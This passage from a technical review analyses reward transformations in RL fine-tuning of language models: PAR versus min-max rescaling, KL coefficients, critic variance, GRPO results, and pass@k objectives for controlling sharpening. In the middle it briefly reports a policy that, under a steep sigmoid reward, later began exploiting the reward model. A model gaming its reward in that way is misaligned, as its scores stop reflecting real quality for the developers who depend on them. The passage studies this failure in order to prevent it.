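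Much of PAR's advantage may come from its scale rather than its zero point. Min-max rescaling is linear, so for a given range it has the same optimum as the original reward with a stronger KL penalty. If the rewards span a range of 10, the effective coefficient rises from 0.005 to 0.05. Min-max rescaling came within four points of PAR. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with the original reward, but the benchmark table doesn't include a run with the original reward and a higher coefficient. The comparison with the log-sigmoid is also hard to interpret, because PAR uses both a different function and a lower zero point.

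Tests with different zeros give more direct evidence. Centred versions of σ and tanh had higher win rates than uncentred ones. Fu and colleagues also tried a steeper sigmoid with its midpoint three points above the reference. Its slope at the reference is 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for PAR. The policy trained with it improved slowly at first and later began to exploit the reward model. The change in steepness may have contributed to the later failure, but a misplaced zero should cause a slow start like this one.

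One reference response was enough for PAR. Runs with one to ten references had similar rewards and win rates, while σ(r), which uses no reference, did much worse than PAR with one. A single random reference gives the same expected reward as ten but with more noise, so this result makes sense when each prompt appears only once or twice in training.

PAR's win rate held steady in a second pass through the data, while min–max rescaling's declined. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, PPO with the original reward eventually collapsed for Gemma2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and PAR prevented this. For Qwen3 4B, neither version collapsed and PAR brought no clear gain. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on a run's best checkpoint. It mainly lengthens the period in which a developer can stop training and still have a good model.

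They attribute the stability to the critic, whose task is easier when rewards are bounded. Their theorem limits the variance of the critic's target to 1/(1 − γ)². At their setting of γ = 0.999, this limit is one million, which is far too loose to explain the stability. A simpler argument, which ignores the KL penalty, is that a single final reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25.

The results with GRPO, which has no critic, are consistent with their explanation. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate under the original reward fell from about 0.68 to 0.52, while PAR ended near 0.62 and DPO near 0.74. With Qwen3 4B, the original reward ended slightly higher than PAR, at 0.84 compared with 0.81. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also affect these results, because it undoes most of the change in scale and leaves only the curvature of σ.

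### Reading difficulty from the reward level

A prompt term can also matter when an algorithm uses the level of the reward to decide which prompts are hard. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, examine this in a study of sharpening, the tendency of reinforcement learning to concentrate a model on solutions it already finds easily. One remedy is to maximise the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They prove that for right-or-wrong rewards this has the same optimum as ordinary training with a different penalty for each prompt,

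β_eff(x) = β/(k(1 − p\*(x))^(k−1)),

where p\*(x) is the success rate of the optimal policy. Take β = 0.5 and k = 4. On a hard prompt that the reference policy solves 10% of the time, β_eff is 0.56 and the success rate rises to 40%, compared with 45% under ordinary training. On an easy prompt with a success rate of 80%, β_eff is about 18 and the rate rises only to 81%, compared with 97%. In experiments on mathematics and programming, training with k above 1 usually gave smaller gains for a single attempt and larger ones when the model had many attempts.

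Here zero means failure on every prompt. With graded rewards, the objective becomes the expected highest reward among k responses. Adding h(x) to every reward for prompt x raises that maximum by h(x) for every policy, so the optimum does not change. But the prompt's average reward also rises by h(x), so the prompt would count as easier under a rule that treats a low average as a sign of difficulty. Matrenok and colleagues therefore assume that rewards have a common range with the same meaning on every prompt, such as the share of tests that a program passes.

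A reward model trained on comparisons does not provide such a range. Centring its scores for each prompt doesn't solve the problem, because it gives every prompt the same average score and so removes any information about difficulty.

For programming, Matrenok and colleagues replace rewards with ranks among the reference policy's responses, as QRPO does. These ranks do not depend on h(x), but for continuous rewards they are spread evenly on every prompt, so they do not distinguish hard prompts either. Ties can reverse the intended emphasis. Suppose each program passes every test or fails them all. If one in ten passes, failure has a rank of 0.9 and success a rank of 1. If nine in ten pass, the ranks are 0.1 and 1. The transformed reward increases with rank, so for any k, success has a smaller advantage over failure on the harder prompt, although a larger k narrows the difference. GRPO largely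 removes this imbalance by dividing by the standard deviation, but the single-response method of Matrenok and colleagues does not include this division.
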